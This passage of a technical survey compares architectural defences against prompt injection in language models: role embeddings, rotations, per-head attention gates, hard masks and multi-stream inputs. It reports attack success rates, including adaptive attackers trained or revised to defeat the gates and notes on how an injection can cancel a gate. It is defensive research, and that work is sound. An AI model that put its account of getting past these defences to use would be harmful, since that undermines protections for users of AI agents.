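Some heads may well give delimiters logits that high, and tokens near the delimiter can pass the information on. But an injected sentence may be thousands of tokens from the real marker and close to text that imitates a new turn. Ye and colleagues found that a system prompt's Systemness fell quickly with distance, which fits this argument. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the fading, and benchmarks with short documents would hardly reveal it.

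### Adding a role vector to every token

Wu and colleagues' own method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), marks every token. It adds a learned vector to each token's embedding:

input vector = E_token[x] + E_role[h]

Here x is the token's number in the vocabulary and h is its role (system, user, data or the model's own output). The idea comes from BERT, an earlier language model that used such vectors to tell two passages apart. In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, four roles add only 16,384 parameters.

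This gives an attention head a simple way to distinguish content from instructions. If we ignore the rescaling before attention, the logit of a content token in the first layer is

q · W(e + s) / √d = q · We / √d + q · Ws / √d

where e is the token's embedding, s the role vector for data and W the head's key matrix. The last term is the same for every content token. A head can therefore learn to lower the logits of a whole email by, say, 2.3, which cuts each of its tokens to a tenth of its former weight relative to the instruction. The value vectors also receive a constant addition, so later layers can learn that the information came from content. An injected sentence and the invoice details get the same shift, so any difference in how the model treats them has to come from elsewhere.

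Wu and colleagues trained the role vectors along with all the model's weights, mainly in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. One set of experiments used about 50,000 short tasks, with or without injected instructions. The other used longer chat data, part of which GPT-4o had split into system, user and data sections. ISE raised the average share of failed attacks by up to 15.75 percentage points in the first set and 18.68 in the second, while scores for general instruction following stayed level or improved.

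Other groups later got conflicting results when they tested how much ISE helps. The table shows Ma and colleagues' average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on short tasks.

| Marking | Ordinary training | Training with injections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text headings | 47% | 26% |
| Delimiters | 51% | 15% |
| Delimiters and ISE | 33% | 3% |
| Delimiters, ISE and context-aware vectors | 26% | 2% |

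The last row is Ma and colleagues' own method. Before the model's first layer, the method summarises each section separately and lets the summaries attend to one another, so the vector added to a token can also depend on the token's context.

ISE clearly helped here, but it lowered the model's score for general ability from 84 to 79. It also made no difference in long dialogues with tools. After ordinary training, injections in those dialogues succeeded 57% of the time with delimiters and 58% with ISE. When the training data included injections, both rates fell below 5%.

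### Rotating the embeddings of content tokens

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replace the addition with a rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The model splits the embedding of each content token into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. It preserves the length of every vector and the angles between content tokens, so at the input the words of an email keep the relations that pretraining established among them.

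Suppose embeddings have only two components, with "summarise" at (3, 1) and "invoice" at (1, 2). A head has the query (2, 0), uses the embeddings as keys, and doesn't divide the scores by √d. For comparison, take an ISE role vector of (−2, 0).

| | As instruction | As content, ISE | As content, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "summarise" | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Its logit | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| "invoice" | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
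| Its logit | 2 | −2 | −4 |

ISE lowers both logits by 4, while ASIDE lowers one by 8 and the other by 6 because a rotation's effect depends on the word. A head with the query (0, 2) would instead give "summarise" a higher logit as content (6) than as an instruction (2), so different heads can specialise in the instruction and content versions of a word.

With only two components, the rotated "summarise" could easily match another word's ordinary embedding. Real embeddings have thousands of components, and Zverev and colleagues rely on evidence that these embeddings fill only part of the available space, which leaves room for rotated copies.

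The experiments used six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 51,800 ordinary tasks with no injections. Each model had three versions: one with delimiters and a prompt explaining what each part was, one with ISE and one with ASIDE.

The SEP benchmark measures *instruction-data separation* by placing a small extra instruction once among the instructions and once in the data. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the extra instruction in the data, counting only cases in which it follows it among the instructions. ASIDE scored between 12 and 44 points higher than the delimiter version. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the scores were 45% with delimiters, 35% with ISE and 71% with ASIDE.

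The largest gain, in Mistral-7B, calls for some caution because the score counts only the extra instructions that the model follows when they are placed among the real ones. Mistral-7B followed just 25% of them there with ASIDE, down from 45% with delimiters.

The next table gives attack success rates averaged over the six models. BIPIA and StruQ test indirect injection. StruQ's harder version adds the attack at both the start and the end of the data. The last four tests are direct attacks.

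| Test | Delimiters | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, harder | 45% | 51% | 36% |
| TensorTrust | 45% | 47% | 37% |
| Gandalf | 56% | 53% | 47% |
| Purple | 73% | 75% | 70% |
| RuLES | 72% | 75% | 72% |

A likely reason for the improvement is that the training data gave the model very little practice in obeying rotated text. But on the harder StruQ test, nearly all of the average gain came from Qwen3 and Mistral, while the other four models averaged 50% with delimiters and 49% with ASIDE. The results for Qwen3 with delimiters also varied greatly between runs. All of the attacks were fixed in advance, so the table provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts.

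ISE did no better than delimiters overall here, unlike in Ma and colleagues' results. The two groups used similar data but different prompts and training settings, and neither group explains the disagreement.

### What the rotation changes inside the model

Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. They replaced the data with another instruction in half the examples, so wording alone did not reliably distinguish the two. In Llama-3.1-8B with delimiters alone, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ISE and ASIDE, they were perfect from the start. ISE's advantage disappeared in later layers, while ASIDE's accuracy remained the highest throughout.

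They also looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to instructions. It was active on 39% of the tokens in injected instructions with delimiters and 15% with ASIDE. The injected words are the same in both cases, but the model is less likely to represent them as an instruction with ASIDE, which is close to what a defence against role confusion should do.

A further experiment, unlike either measurement, shows that the rotation protects the model. When the researchers gave only the injected tokens their unrotated embeddings, the model followed the injection almost twice as often.

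Fine-tuning could have trained the early layers to undo the rotation, which would have made it useless. To check this, Zverev and colleagues compared each model's vectors at the last prompt position with the delimiter model's. For ASIDE, the cosine similarity rose from about 0 to 0.8 by layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9. Later layers therefore seem to compensate for much of the rotation, but not all of it.

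Of eight rotation angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees, 90 degrees gave Qwen3-8B the best separation score, and the score fell steadily on either side. A 180-degree rotation moves each vector further from the original but leaves it on the same line, which may make it harder for the model to handle the two versions separately.

### Repeating the mark in later layers

If the mark fades as it passes through the model, the obvious remedy is to apply it again. Kariyappa and Suh's method, Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), gives every layer its own set of role vectors:

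x′ = x + s_layer[role]

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

All the versions they trained resisted simple injections almost perfectly, so only the optimised attack could separate them. Its success rates were:

| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38% | 48% | 4% |
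| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29% | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77% | 20% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13% | 4% | 3% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row, though its lead over ISE in the last row was small. The attack ran for a limited number of steps, and a longer one might have narrowed the gaps. The tests covered only single-turn tasks and did not compare AIR with ASIDE.

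Kariyappa and Suh found that role vectors with the usual starting values barely changed Qwen's internal vectors, which are much bigger than Llama's. Starting with role vectors five times as large improved the defence.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, address the same problem with a learned multiplier that strengthens the role embedding. In every layer, they also add a number to each attention logit based on the roles of the two tokens involved. This mainly stops the model's reply and the user's text from attending to untrusted tokens.

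In Llama-3-8B, the complete design cut the injection success rate on the main test from 33% to 0.7%. When the researchers then switched off the change to the logits but kept the role embeddings, 72% of the injections succeeded. Across four models and four tests, success rates without the logit change ranged from 8% to 98%. The role embeddings were still in the input, but they evidently didn't stop Llama-3-8B from obeying most of the injections. They could still be useful, because the model had learned to work with both components and might have used the embeddings better if it had trained with them alone.

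The complete design's low rates also depend on unusually precise labels. In its training examples, only the injected sentence was labeled untrusted and the document around it was labeled trusted, so a model can do well by ignoring everything untrusted. A real application would have to label the supplier's whole email as untrusted, and the design would then suppress the invoice details too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate content just as it suppresses an attack.

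### Who sets the mark

All of these role embeddings rely on the application to mark which tokens are content. Their main advantage over delimiters and writing style is that, as with steering, whoever wrote the text cannot change the mark. An email client, for example, can mark all text from the inbox as content, whatever the sender writes.

The application doesn't always know which role a piece of text should have. If a user pastes an email into the chat below a question, both may receive the user's role vector, and the model gets no sign that the email's mark might be wrong. ASIDE's experiment with unrotated injections gives some idea of how much such errors matter, since the wrong embedding almost doubled the rate of obedience. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to applications where the roles are known in advance and leave the others to future work.

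Legitimate instructions can also arrive as content, as when a user asks an assistant to carry out the setup steps in a manual. Marking those steps "never act on this" would block the request, so the model still has to infer what the user has authorised.

A model can still follow injected instructions when every token's role is marked correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B with ASIDE, probes could read each token's role perfectly from the first layer, but 41% of the StruQ injections still succeeded, compared with 43% for the delimiter version. The role information was available to later layers, but they mostly didn't use it to refuse. Training with conflicting instructions can teach them to use it, but what they learn may not generalize well. In the tests reported in *Heads of Security*, adaptive attacks often defeated SecAlign, and ASIDE models mostly failed to produce usable tool calls.

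### Ignoring content instead of processing it

The mark can also have too strong an effect, so that the model ignores the marked text altogether. Attack success rate doesn't detect this failure, because a reply counts as safe whether the model used the supplier's sentence as information or ignored it.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes the two. In one task, the model must list every university in a document, and the researchers insert a question about another university. A model that obeys the insertion answers the question. One that treats it as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores it leaves that university out. Other tasks involve counting, translation and editing. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

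| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 8% | 50% |
| ISE | 14% | 20% | 54% |
| ASIDE | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 26% | 67% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a reply can both answer the question and process it as data, or do neither.

All three defences made the model ignore more of the text it should have used. SecAlign still had the best result on both security and processing, so marking every embedding didn't produce better separation here than delimiters with preference training. The versions differed in their training, and the inserted questions were fixed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks.

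Hermon and colleagues then showed that much of this loss was avoidable. They gave the SecAlign model further preference training, in which they ranked processing the inserted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. On the editing task, which they had left out of training, the model then ignored 17% of insertions, down from 54%. It obeyed about 1% both before and after.

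## Gates that limit attention to untrusted tokens

Role vectors and rotations mark where a token came from, but the model still has to learn how to use the mark. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it to change attention directly. They give each head a few trained numbers that set how strongly it attends to untrusted text, without changing the model's own weights.

### How the gates work

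The application assigns every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel normally holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output, while the untrusted channel holds tool outputs. The third channel holds the chat template's tokens, including the start token, which usually acts as an attention sink.

Each head has a separate gate for every combination of the attending token's channel and the attended token's channel. The gate changes the attention logit:

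s′ = s + log σ(g)

Here s is the ordinary logit, g is the trained number, and σ maps g to a value between 0 and 1. As in attention steering, this addition multiplies the token's weight before normalisation. The multiplier is σ(g), so a value near 0 nearly closes the gate. If all of a head's gates are equal, they cancel during normalisation, so training can start with every gate at 0.73 without changing the model.

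Unlike the output gates that remove attention sinks, these gates act before normalisation, so they can favour some tokens over others within a head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between an instruction and an email. A gate of 1 on the instruction and 0.1 on the email raises the instruction's share from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If the email then becomes ten times as long, with similar logits, its total weight before normalisation is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the instruction's share falls back to 50%. The gate lowers the email's logits by a fixed ln 10, or about 2.3, and under the dilution formula a tenfold increase in content offsets that reduction.

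In a head with a strong sink, the instruction gains much less, because most of the attention taken from the email goes to the sink. If the start token has 80% of the attention and the instruction and the email have 10% each, the same gate cuts the email to 1% but raises the instruction only to 11%.

The learned sink logit in GPT-OSS models also needs gates. If the gates lowered every token's logit equally but left the sink logit unchanged, attention would shift to the sink even in a prompt with no untrusted tokens. Shilov and colleagues therefore treat the sink as a fourth channel, which tokens can attend to but which never attends to anything.

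Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so nine gates per head add 46,080 trained parameters. SecAlign's add-on weights for the same model contain 349 million. GPT-OSS-20B needs 18,432 gate parameters, including those for the sink. The gates are trained on the same preference data as SecAlign++, the newer version of SecAlign used in all comparisons here.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Fixed injections show little difference between the defences. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, they never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting, even with no defence. Shilov and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections that work on a chosen target. In this *black-box* attack, the attacker observes only the target's behaviour. An attack counted as successful if the agent's first tool call was the one the attacker wanted.

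| Attacker trained against | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of attacks with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, succeeded in 36% of its attacks on that model.

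Oddly, the attacker trained against the gates did worse against them than the one trained against SecAlign. Only 3% of its attempts succeeded during training, compared with 80% for the SecAlign attacker, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10% figure therefore shows that it is hard to learn to beat the gates from scratch, but it is a poor guide to how well the best attack of this kind would do.

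Attackers with access to a model's internals (*white-box* attackers) did much better. Shilov and colleagues had an AI model revise a strong automated white-box attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. The revised attack needed 2.6–2.7 times as much computation to succeed on half of the AgentDojo cases with the gates as with SecAlign or no defence. On InjecAgent, it needed 3.2–3.6 times as much.

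But with its full computation budget on InjecAgent, it found a successful attack in 95% of cases with no defence, 100% with SecAlign and 90% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, where cost limited the test to 20 cases, it succeeded in 12 with no defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. The difference between 6 and 7 is no evidence that either defence is better than the other.

The unrevised attack, with the same budget, had succeeded against the gates in only 2% of the InjecAgent cases. The revision also raised the attack's success rate against the undefended model from 31% to 95%, so not all of the increase against the gates came from tailoring the attack to them. Still, testing only the unrevised attack would have made the gates seem much more effective than they were.

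As with steering, an injection can cancel a gate of 0.1 in one head by raising its own logits there by 2.3. But the gates differ between heads, and the same text has to overcome many of them at once. This may be why the attack still works but takes more computation.

### What the defended models can still do

A defence can also make a model perform worse on prompts that contain no attack. Shilov and colleagues tested this with ordinary exam questions, marking the whole prompt as trusted. Without worked examples in the prompt, every version scored close to its base model. The table gives accuracy with worked examples. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

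| Model | GSM8K, one example | MMLU, five examples | MMLU-Pro, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 83% | 56% |
| with SecAlign | 2% | 28% | 16% |
| with gates | 93% | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 82% | 68% |
| with SecAlign | 71% | 54% | 59% |
| with ASIDE | 93% | 74% | 52% |
| with gates | 92% | 80% | 67% |

The Llama model with SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. When the researchers put each example in its own turn, the model's MMLU score recovered to 82%.

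Similar problems occurred in conversations. In a test of 100 three-turn conversations, each turn contained a separate instruction, and one turn also contained untrusted data. Llama-3.3-70B completed 97–100% of the instructions, and the gates made almost no difference. With SecAlign, the completion rate on the second turn fell to 43% when that turn contained the data. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food, then asked how to prepare the food named in the data, chocolate chip cookies. The SecAlign model gave a recipe for pad thai instead, and returned to that recipe when the third turn asked about something else.

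Each of SecAlign's training examples is a single turn with one instruction followed by data. The model seems to have learned, in part, to obey the first instruction and treat whatever follows as data for it. A gate can't learn this shortcut because its value depends only on the two channels, not on wording or position. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might remove the shortcut from SecAlign.

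ASIDE failed more completely when the model had to use tools. With no attack, GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE finished 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, while the undefended model finished more than 60%. No tool ran in 79 of the 95 tasks. In one, the model wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list but made no call. ASIDE's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore very little evidence that it protects against attacks, since a model that doesn't call tools can't make the attacker's call either.

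ASIDE rotates only outside material, and the prompt contained none when the model failed to make its first call, so the damage must be in the retrained weights. With a lighter form of retraining, the model still finished 64% of the tasks without the rotation but only 8% with it, so the training data alone wasn't responsible. The researchers tried eight versions of ASIDE on this model, which is of a different type from those ASIDE was designed for, and a better adaptation may exist.

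The gates have drawbacks, which appear mainly on one benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on open-ended tasks that require them to revise their plans as they go. WASP tests agents that browse the web. The table shows the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed with no attack, and the attack success rate.

| Benchmark | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, SecAlign | Tasks, gates | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SecAlign | Attacks, gates |
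|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gates stop the model from finishing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. This is probably because every task has at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish, so an agent that never takes instructions from tool outputs will get stuck. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites results for CaMeL, a stricter defence that enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. Agents using CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks, and the defence let no attacks through.

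That can't be the whole explanation, because SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in data, and it raised the score to 41.7%. SecAlign also let through nearly four times as many attacks as the gates did. Perhaps it leaves the model somewhat more likely to act on instructions in tool outputs, whether legitimate or malicious, but nobody has tested this.

A developer can choose how much usefulness to give up for resistance to attacks. Shilov and colleagues trained four sets of gates for GPT-OSS-20B at different learning rates. With the mildest set, the model completed 55% of AgentDyn tasks, down from 58%, and the attack success rate fell from 38% to 9%. The strongest set cut the success rate to 1%, but the model completed only 42% of the tasks. The headline results for GPT-OSS-20B come from that set.

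### What the heads do with untrusted text

Each gate's effect can be read directly after training. Shilov and colleagues compared each head's gate for trusted text with its gate for untrusted text when the token doing the attending was trusted, such as one in the reply. Most heads had reduced their relative attention to untrusted text, but a minority had increased it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest changes were in layers 15–40 and near the top of the model's 80 layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the changes were spread more evenly across layers.

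The defence makes some heads attend more to untrusted text, and the researchers suspected that these heads help the model notice injections. To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time.

| Active gates | Obeyed the injection | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 11% |
| Only in heads that attend less to untrusted text | 0.3% | 4% |
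| Only in heads that attend more to untrusted text | 0.3% | 28% |
| All | 0.4% | 3% |

Full gating cut detection from 11% to 3%. A user of the fully gated model is slightly safer from the injection, but will rarely learn that someone tried it.

In this table, keeping only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text gave nine times the detection rate of the full set, and the model obeyed no more injections. These results alone would favor using only those gates. But the test is weak evidence about protection because the undefended model already obeyed fewer than 1% of these injections, and Shilov and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the partial sets. The result fits the earlier point that attending to a hostile sentence does no harm if the model treats it as something to report.

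The gates also affected how the model represents roles. Shilov and colleagues applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues on AgentDojo and found that undefended GPT-OSS-20B often failed to represent tool outputs as tool text. With the gates, the probes classified tool outputs correctly much more often across the layers, and the Userness of the injected text fell.

The gates can change an untrusted token's vector without touching its embedding, because they also control what untrusted tokens attend to. For example, a sentence in a tool output might attend more to the template token that marks it as tool output, which would change the sentence's vector.

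When the researchers trained the probes for the gated model, they put the tool-tagged passages in the untrusted channel, as an application would. The probes could therefore simply have learned to recognise the gates' effect on a vector, whether or not later layers use that effect to identify the speaker. Shilov and colleagues treat the result as a correlation between better role representation and resistance to injection, which is about all the evidence supports.

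### The same reduction in every head

A much simpler defence reduces attention to untrusted text by one fixed factor throughout the model, with no training. Shilov and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives the factor by which each setting multiplies an untrusted token's weight before normalisation, relative to all other tokens. Task completion was measured under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
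|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 24% | 47% | 38% |
| Factor of 0.24 everywhere | 61% | 11% | 51% | 24% |
| Factor of 0.09 everywhere | 51% | 1.5% | 32% | 5% |
| Factor of 0.04 everywhere | 23% | below 0.4% | 3% | below 0.4% |
| Learned gates, second strongest | 62% | 1.7% | 46% | 4% |
| Learned gates, strongest | 60% | 1.1% | 39% | 0.9% |

A uniform factor stops these attacks, which is further evidence that injections depend on attention. But the model also needs that attention for its task. At a factor of 0.09, close to the gate of 0.1 in the earlier example, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the second-strongest learned gates, though the model completed far fewer tasks.

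The difference probably comes from letting some heads keep reading the tool output while others mostly stop. Differences between channels may also contribute, because a learned gate, unlike the uniform factor, can limit the reply's attention to a tool output by a different amount than the tool output's attention to itself. Learning one gate for each pair of channels, shared by all heads, would separate the two explanations.

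These attacks were also fixed in advance, so the table doesn't show how a uniform factor would hold up against the trained attackers.

### Masks that forbid attention outright

A gate can come close to zero but never reaches it. A *hard mask* sets the logit to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so the masked token's attention weight is exactly zero whatever the text contains.

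Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes such a mask for existing models. The application ranks every token by source, from the system prompt at the top to web content at the bottom, and attaches a cryptographic signature so that nobody can alter the rank. Gupta proves that if no token can attend to a less trusted one in any layer, the vector at each position is independent of all less trusted tokens. Only attention moves information between positions, so the mask blocks any direct flow from less trusted tokens. Information can't flow through an intermediate token either. If the intermediate token is less trusted than the destination, the destination can't attend to it. Otherwise, the mask has already kept the intermediate token from receiving information from the untrusted text.

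This protects less than it seems to. If the developer's instruction comes before the email, the causal mask already keeps the email out of the instruction's vectors. Gupta's design also leaves the reply exposed, because each generated token takes the lowest trust level of any token before it. Once a web page enters the prompt, the reply has the page's trust level and can attend to everything on the page, including an injection, without violating the proof's conditions.

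Gupta's formula for the mask also restricts attention in the opposite direction from the proof. It stops less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones, so when writing that same reply, the model could not attend to its system prompt or the user's question.

Gupta reports that none of 346 fixed attack prompts succeeded, that 93% of the output on ordinary tasks matched the unmodified model token for token, and that a reply took about 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4. Because the formula and proof conflict, it is hard to know which rule produced these results. The experiments also replaced only 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, while the proof requires the mask in every layer. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a hard mask is safe or efficient.

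A mask that really kept untrusted text out of the reply would stop the model from summarising the email, because no information from the email would reach the summary. Pant and colleagues exempt hard masks from their theorem on the limits of defences, but only where untrusted text can't enter the trusted computation that controls behaviour. A summariser that writes its reply in one pass can't meet that condition and still summarise the email.

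The attention penalty of Zhang and colleagues is close to a hard mask, because it starts as one large number that is the same in every head and layer. On Llama-3-8B, two white-box attacks succeeded 51% and 48% of the time with no defence and less than 2% with the complete design. Fine-tuning on the same data without the design reduced the rates to 3% and 20%, so training accounts for much of the protection against the first attack but less against the second.

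Those rates, though far lower, aren't comparable to the 90% that the revised white-box attack reached against the learned gates, because the attacks and tasks differed and nobody spent 50 rounds revising an attack against this design. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how much the penalty reduces usefulness with real documents. They tested usefulness on general requests with no untrusted text, where the defended Llama model did about as well as the original. The uniform factors give a rough idea of the loss when an application labels entire tool outputs as untrusted. At a factor of 0.04, which is still milder than a near-hard mask, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3% of its AgentDyn tasks, though it had no training to help it adjust.

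Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing attention only moderately for sources of mixed trust and using a separate detector to find the passages that need stricter treatment. The application would then depend on the detector again, at least for those sources.

### Where gates cannot reach

These gates need a separate logit for every pair of tokens. Linear attention, which some newer models use in some of their layers to save computation, doesn't have one. It adds each token's information to a running state of fixed size, which mixes the email with the instruction before later tokens read from it. Shilov and colleagues say that such layers would need a different mechanism. One could weaken untrusted tokens as they enter the state, but then every later token would get the same weakened version, even where close attention to the email is appropriate. In a model with both kinds of layer, gates on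 the softmax layers alone would not limit the influence of untrusted tokens through the linear layers.

Like role embeddings, the gates depend entirely on the application's labels and can't detect which instructions a user has authorised. Tool outputs are simple to label when they are clearly separate, but a single web page often mixes trusted and untrusted text. For WASP, Shilov and colleagues marked material that users can write, such as posts and issue titles, as untrusted, and fixed parts of the page, such as buttons, as trusted.

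*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that work from screenshots, where treating the whole screen as untrusted would make the agent useless. It proposes labelling each region by who can influence the displayed value, regardless of who wrote it. A price or a date can stay visible even if an outsider chose it, because it has no room for an instruction. The system hides everything else until a rule establishes that it is trusted. Hiding a region by mistake may leave the agent unable to read a button, but trusting one by mistake would give an attacker's text the same access to the model as the user's words.

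## Separate streams and encoders for instructions

Gates and role embeddings leave instructions and content in one sequence of tokens. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead give each role its own sequence, called a *stream*. Their main aim was speed, since an ordinary chat model must finish reading a message before it can start to answer. They also expected streams to help the model distinguish its sources and so make prompt injection harder.

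### One stream for each role

Suppose the developer's instruction, the supplier's email and the reply each have a stream:

| Row | Instruction | Email | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise | Invoice | – |
| 2 | briefly | 4417 | – |
| 3 | – | overdue | Invoice |

The model works through the table one row at a time, taking in new input tokens and predicting the reply's next token at each step. A dash marks an empty slot, which other tokens can't attend to.

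This requires three changes to a standard transformer:

- **Positions.** Each stream has its own position counter, so "Summarise" and "Invoice" have the same position. Neither is further from the reply just because the application put it first.
- **Embeddings.** The model adds a learned vector for the stream to each token's embedding, as Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) does for roles.
- **Mask.** A token in row t can attend to a token in row τ of any stream if τ < t.

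The reply's first word, in row 3, can therefore depend on everything in rows 1 and 2 but not on "overdue", which arrives in the same row. (To save time, the training code lets some tokens attend to others in their own row, which Su and colleagues consider harmless.)

The mask also lets instruction tokens attend to the email. "Briefly" is in row 2, so it can attend to the email's first word in row 1. In an ordinary prompt with the instruction first, the causal mask prevents this. To prevent it with streams, the application would have to feed in the whole instruction before the email starts.

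### The security test

Su and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 48,000 ordinary instructions with replies. They trained one version of each model with separate streams for the system prompt, the user input and the reply, and another on the same data joined into one sequence. Neither version was trained to resist attacks.

The table gives attack success rates. StruQ adds an injection after the data in 208 tasks. TensorTrust and Gandalf are direct attacks, in which the user tries to get past an access check or extract a password.

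| Test | 4B, one sequence | 4B, streams | 7B, one sequence | 7B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 81% | 42% | 76% | 42% |
| TensorTrust | 75% | 47% | 76% | 55% |
| Gandalf | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% |

Streams nearly halved the success of indirect injections but made almost no difference on Gandalf. Su and colleagues attribute the Gandalf result to attackers being able to keep trying, but their test used a fixed set of 140 attempts. A more likely reason is that identifying a request as the user's doesn't help if the model hasn't learned to give the system prompt priority.

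Using streams didn't make the models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, the 4B model followed every instruction in 36% of prompts with or without streams, and the 7B model did so in 33% with streams and 32% without. Under looser scoring, which allows things like an extra opening line, streams raised the 4B model's score from 40% to 50% and left the 7B model's at 44%.

Even with streams, the StruQ injections succeeded about as often as they did against ordinary delimiters in tests by Zverev and colleagues, where the average success rate was 46%. The models and training data differed, so the comparison is rough, but the single-sequence models here seem to have been unusually easy to fool. Su and colleagues say only that their baseline joined the three parts together. If it had no role markers, some of the improvement may come from marking who is speaking at all, which delimiters would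 also do.

All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well the streams resist an attacker who adapts to them. *Heads of Security*, which shares an author with this work, tested its gates against adaptive attacks and found weaknesses that fixed injections had missed.

### Which change helped

Su and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately for security. They compared ways of encoding position in the 4B model, but only on IFEval. Under the looser scoring, separate counters reached 50%, while the best alternatives reached 42%. Under strict scoring, an alternative that rotates each stream's position encoding did slightly better than separate counters.

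Another alternative in that comparison shifts each stream's positions by a fixed amount. A shift of zero should be the same as separate counters, but it scored 34%, while separate counters scored 50%. Stream embeddings could explain the difference if the zero-shift version lacked them, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

Researchers disagree about how much ISE's added vectors help, but Zverev and colleagues made injections less successful by rotating the embeddings of content tokens. This shows that marking the embeddings can help by itself, so the stream embeddings may account for much of the gain.

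The mask is a less likely cause if the reply starts after all the input has arrived, because the reply can then attend to every input token, as with an ordinary causal mask. The mask still changes which input tokens can attend to one another, which could affect how the model represents them.

The multi-stream model's advantage may also come partly from timing. It learned from its training data to open with a stock phrase after only a few words of input and continue as more arrived, so it may have been working on the real task before it reached an injection at the end of the data, whereas the single-sequence model had to read the injection before writing anything. Making the multi-stream model wait for the end of the input would show how much of its advantage came from starting early.

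### Labelling a source and isolating it

Streams have separate positions and embeddings, but they still meet in the same softmax. For a head at row t of the reply,

output = sum over streams h and rows τ < t of (α × v)

where the attention weights α sum to one across all the streams together. The dilution formula therefore still applies. The embeddings and positions may help the model learn a larger logit advantage for the instruction, but a longer email can still offset it.

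If the supplier's email contains a command, each of its tokens carries the email stream's embedding. The reply can still attend to the command, even more than to the developer's line. Later layers have to use the embedding to determine that the command has no authority. The paper describes a model that notices an injection in a document stream and ignores it, but this is only an illustration. In the test, the injected text arrived in the user stream.

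*Labelling* a source gives the model information about where a token came from. *Isolating* a source removes a path through which its tokens could affect the computation. To check for isolation, we can change the email and see whether a particular vector changes. If z(S, U) is a vector that the model computes from an instruction S and an email U, then z is isolated from the email if

z(S, U) = z(S, U′)

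for every pair of emails U and U′. A label can't guarantee this, however well the model has learned to use it. The attention penalty of Zhang and colleagues and the learned gates weaken the path from the email without closing it, while a hard mask does close it.

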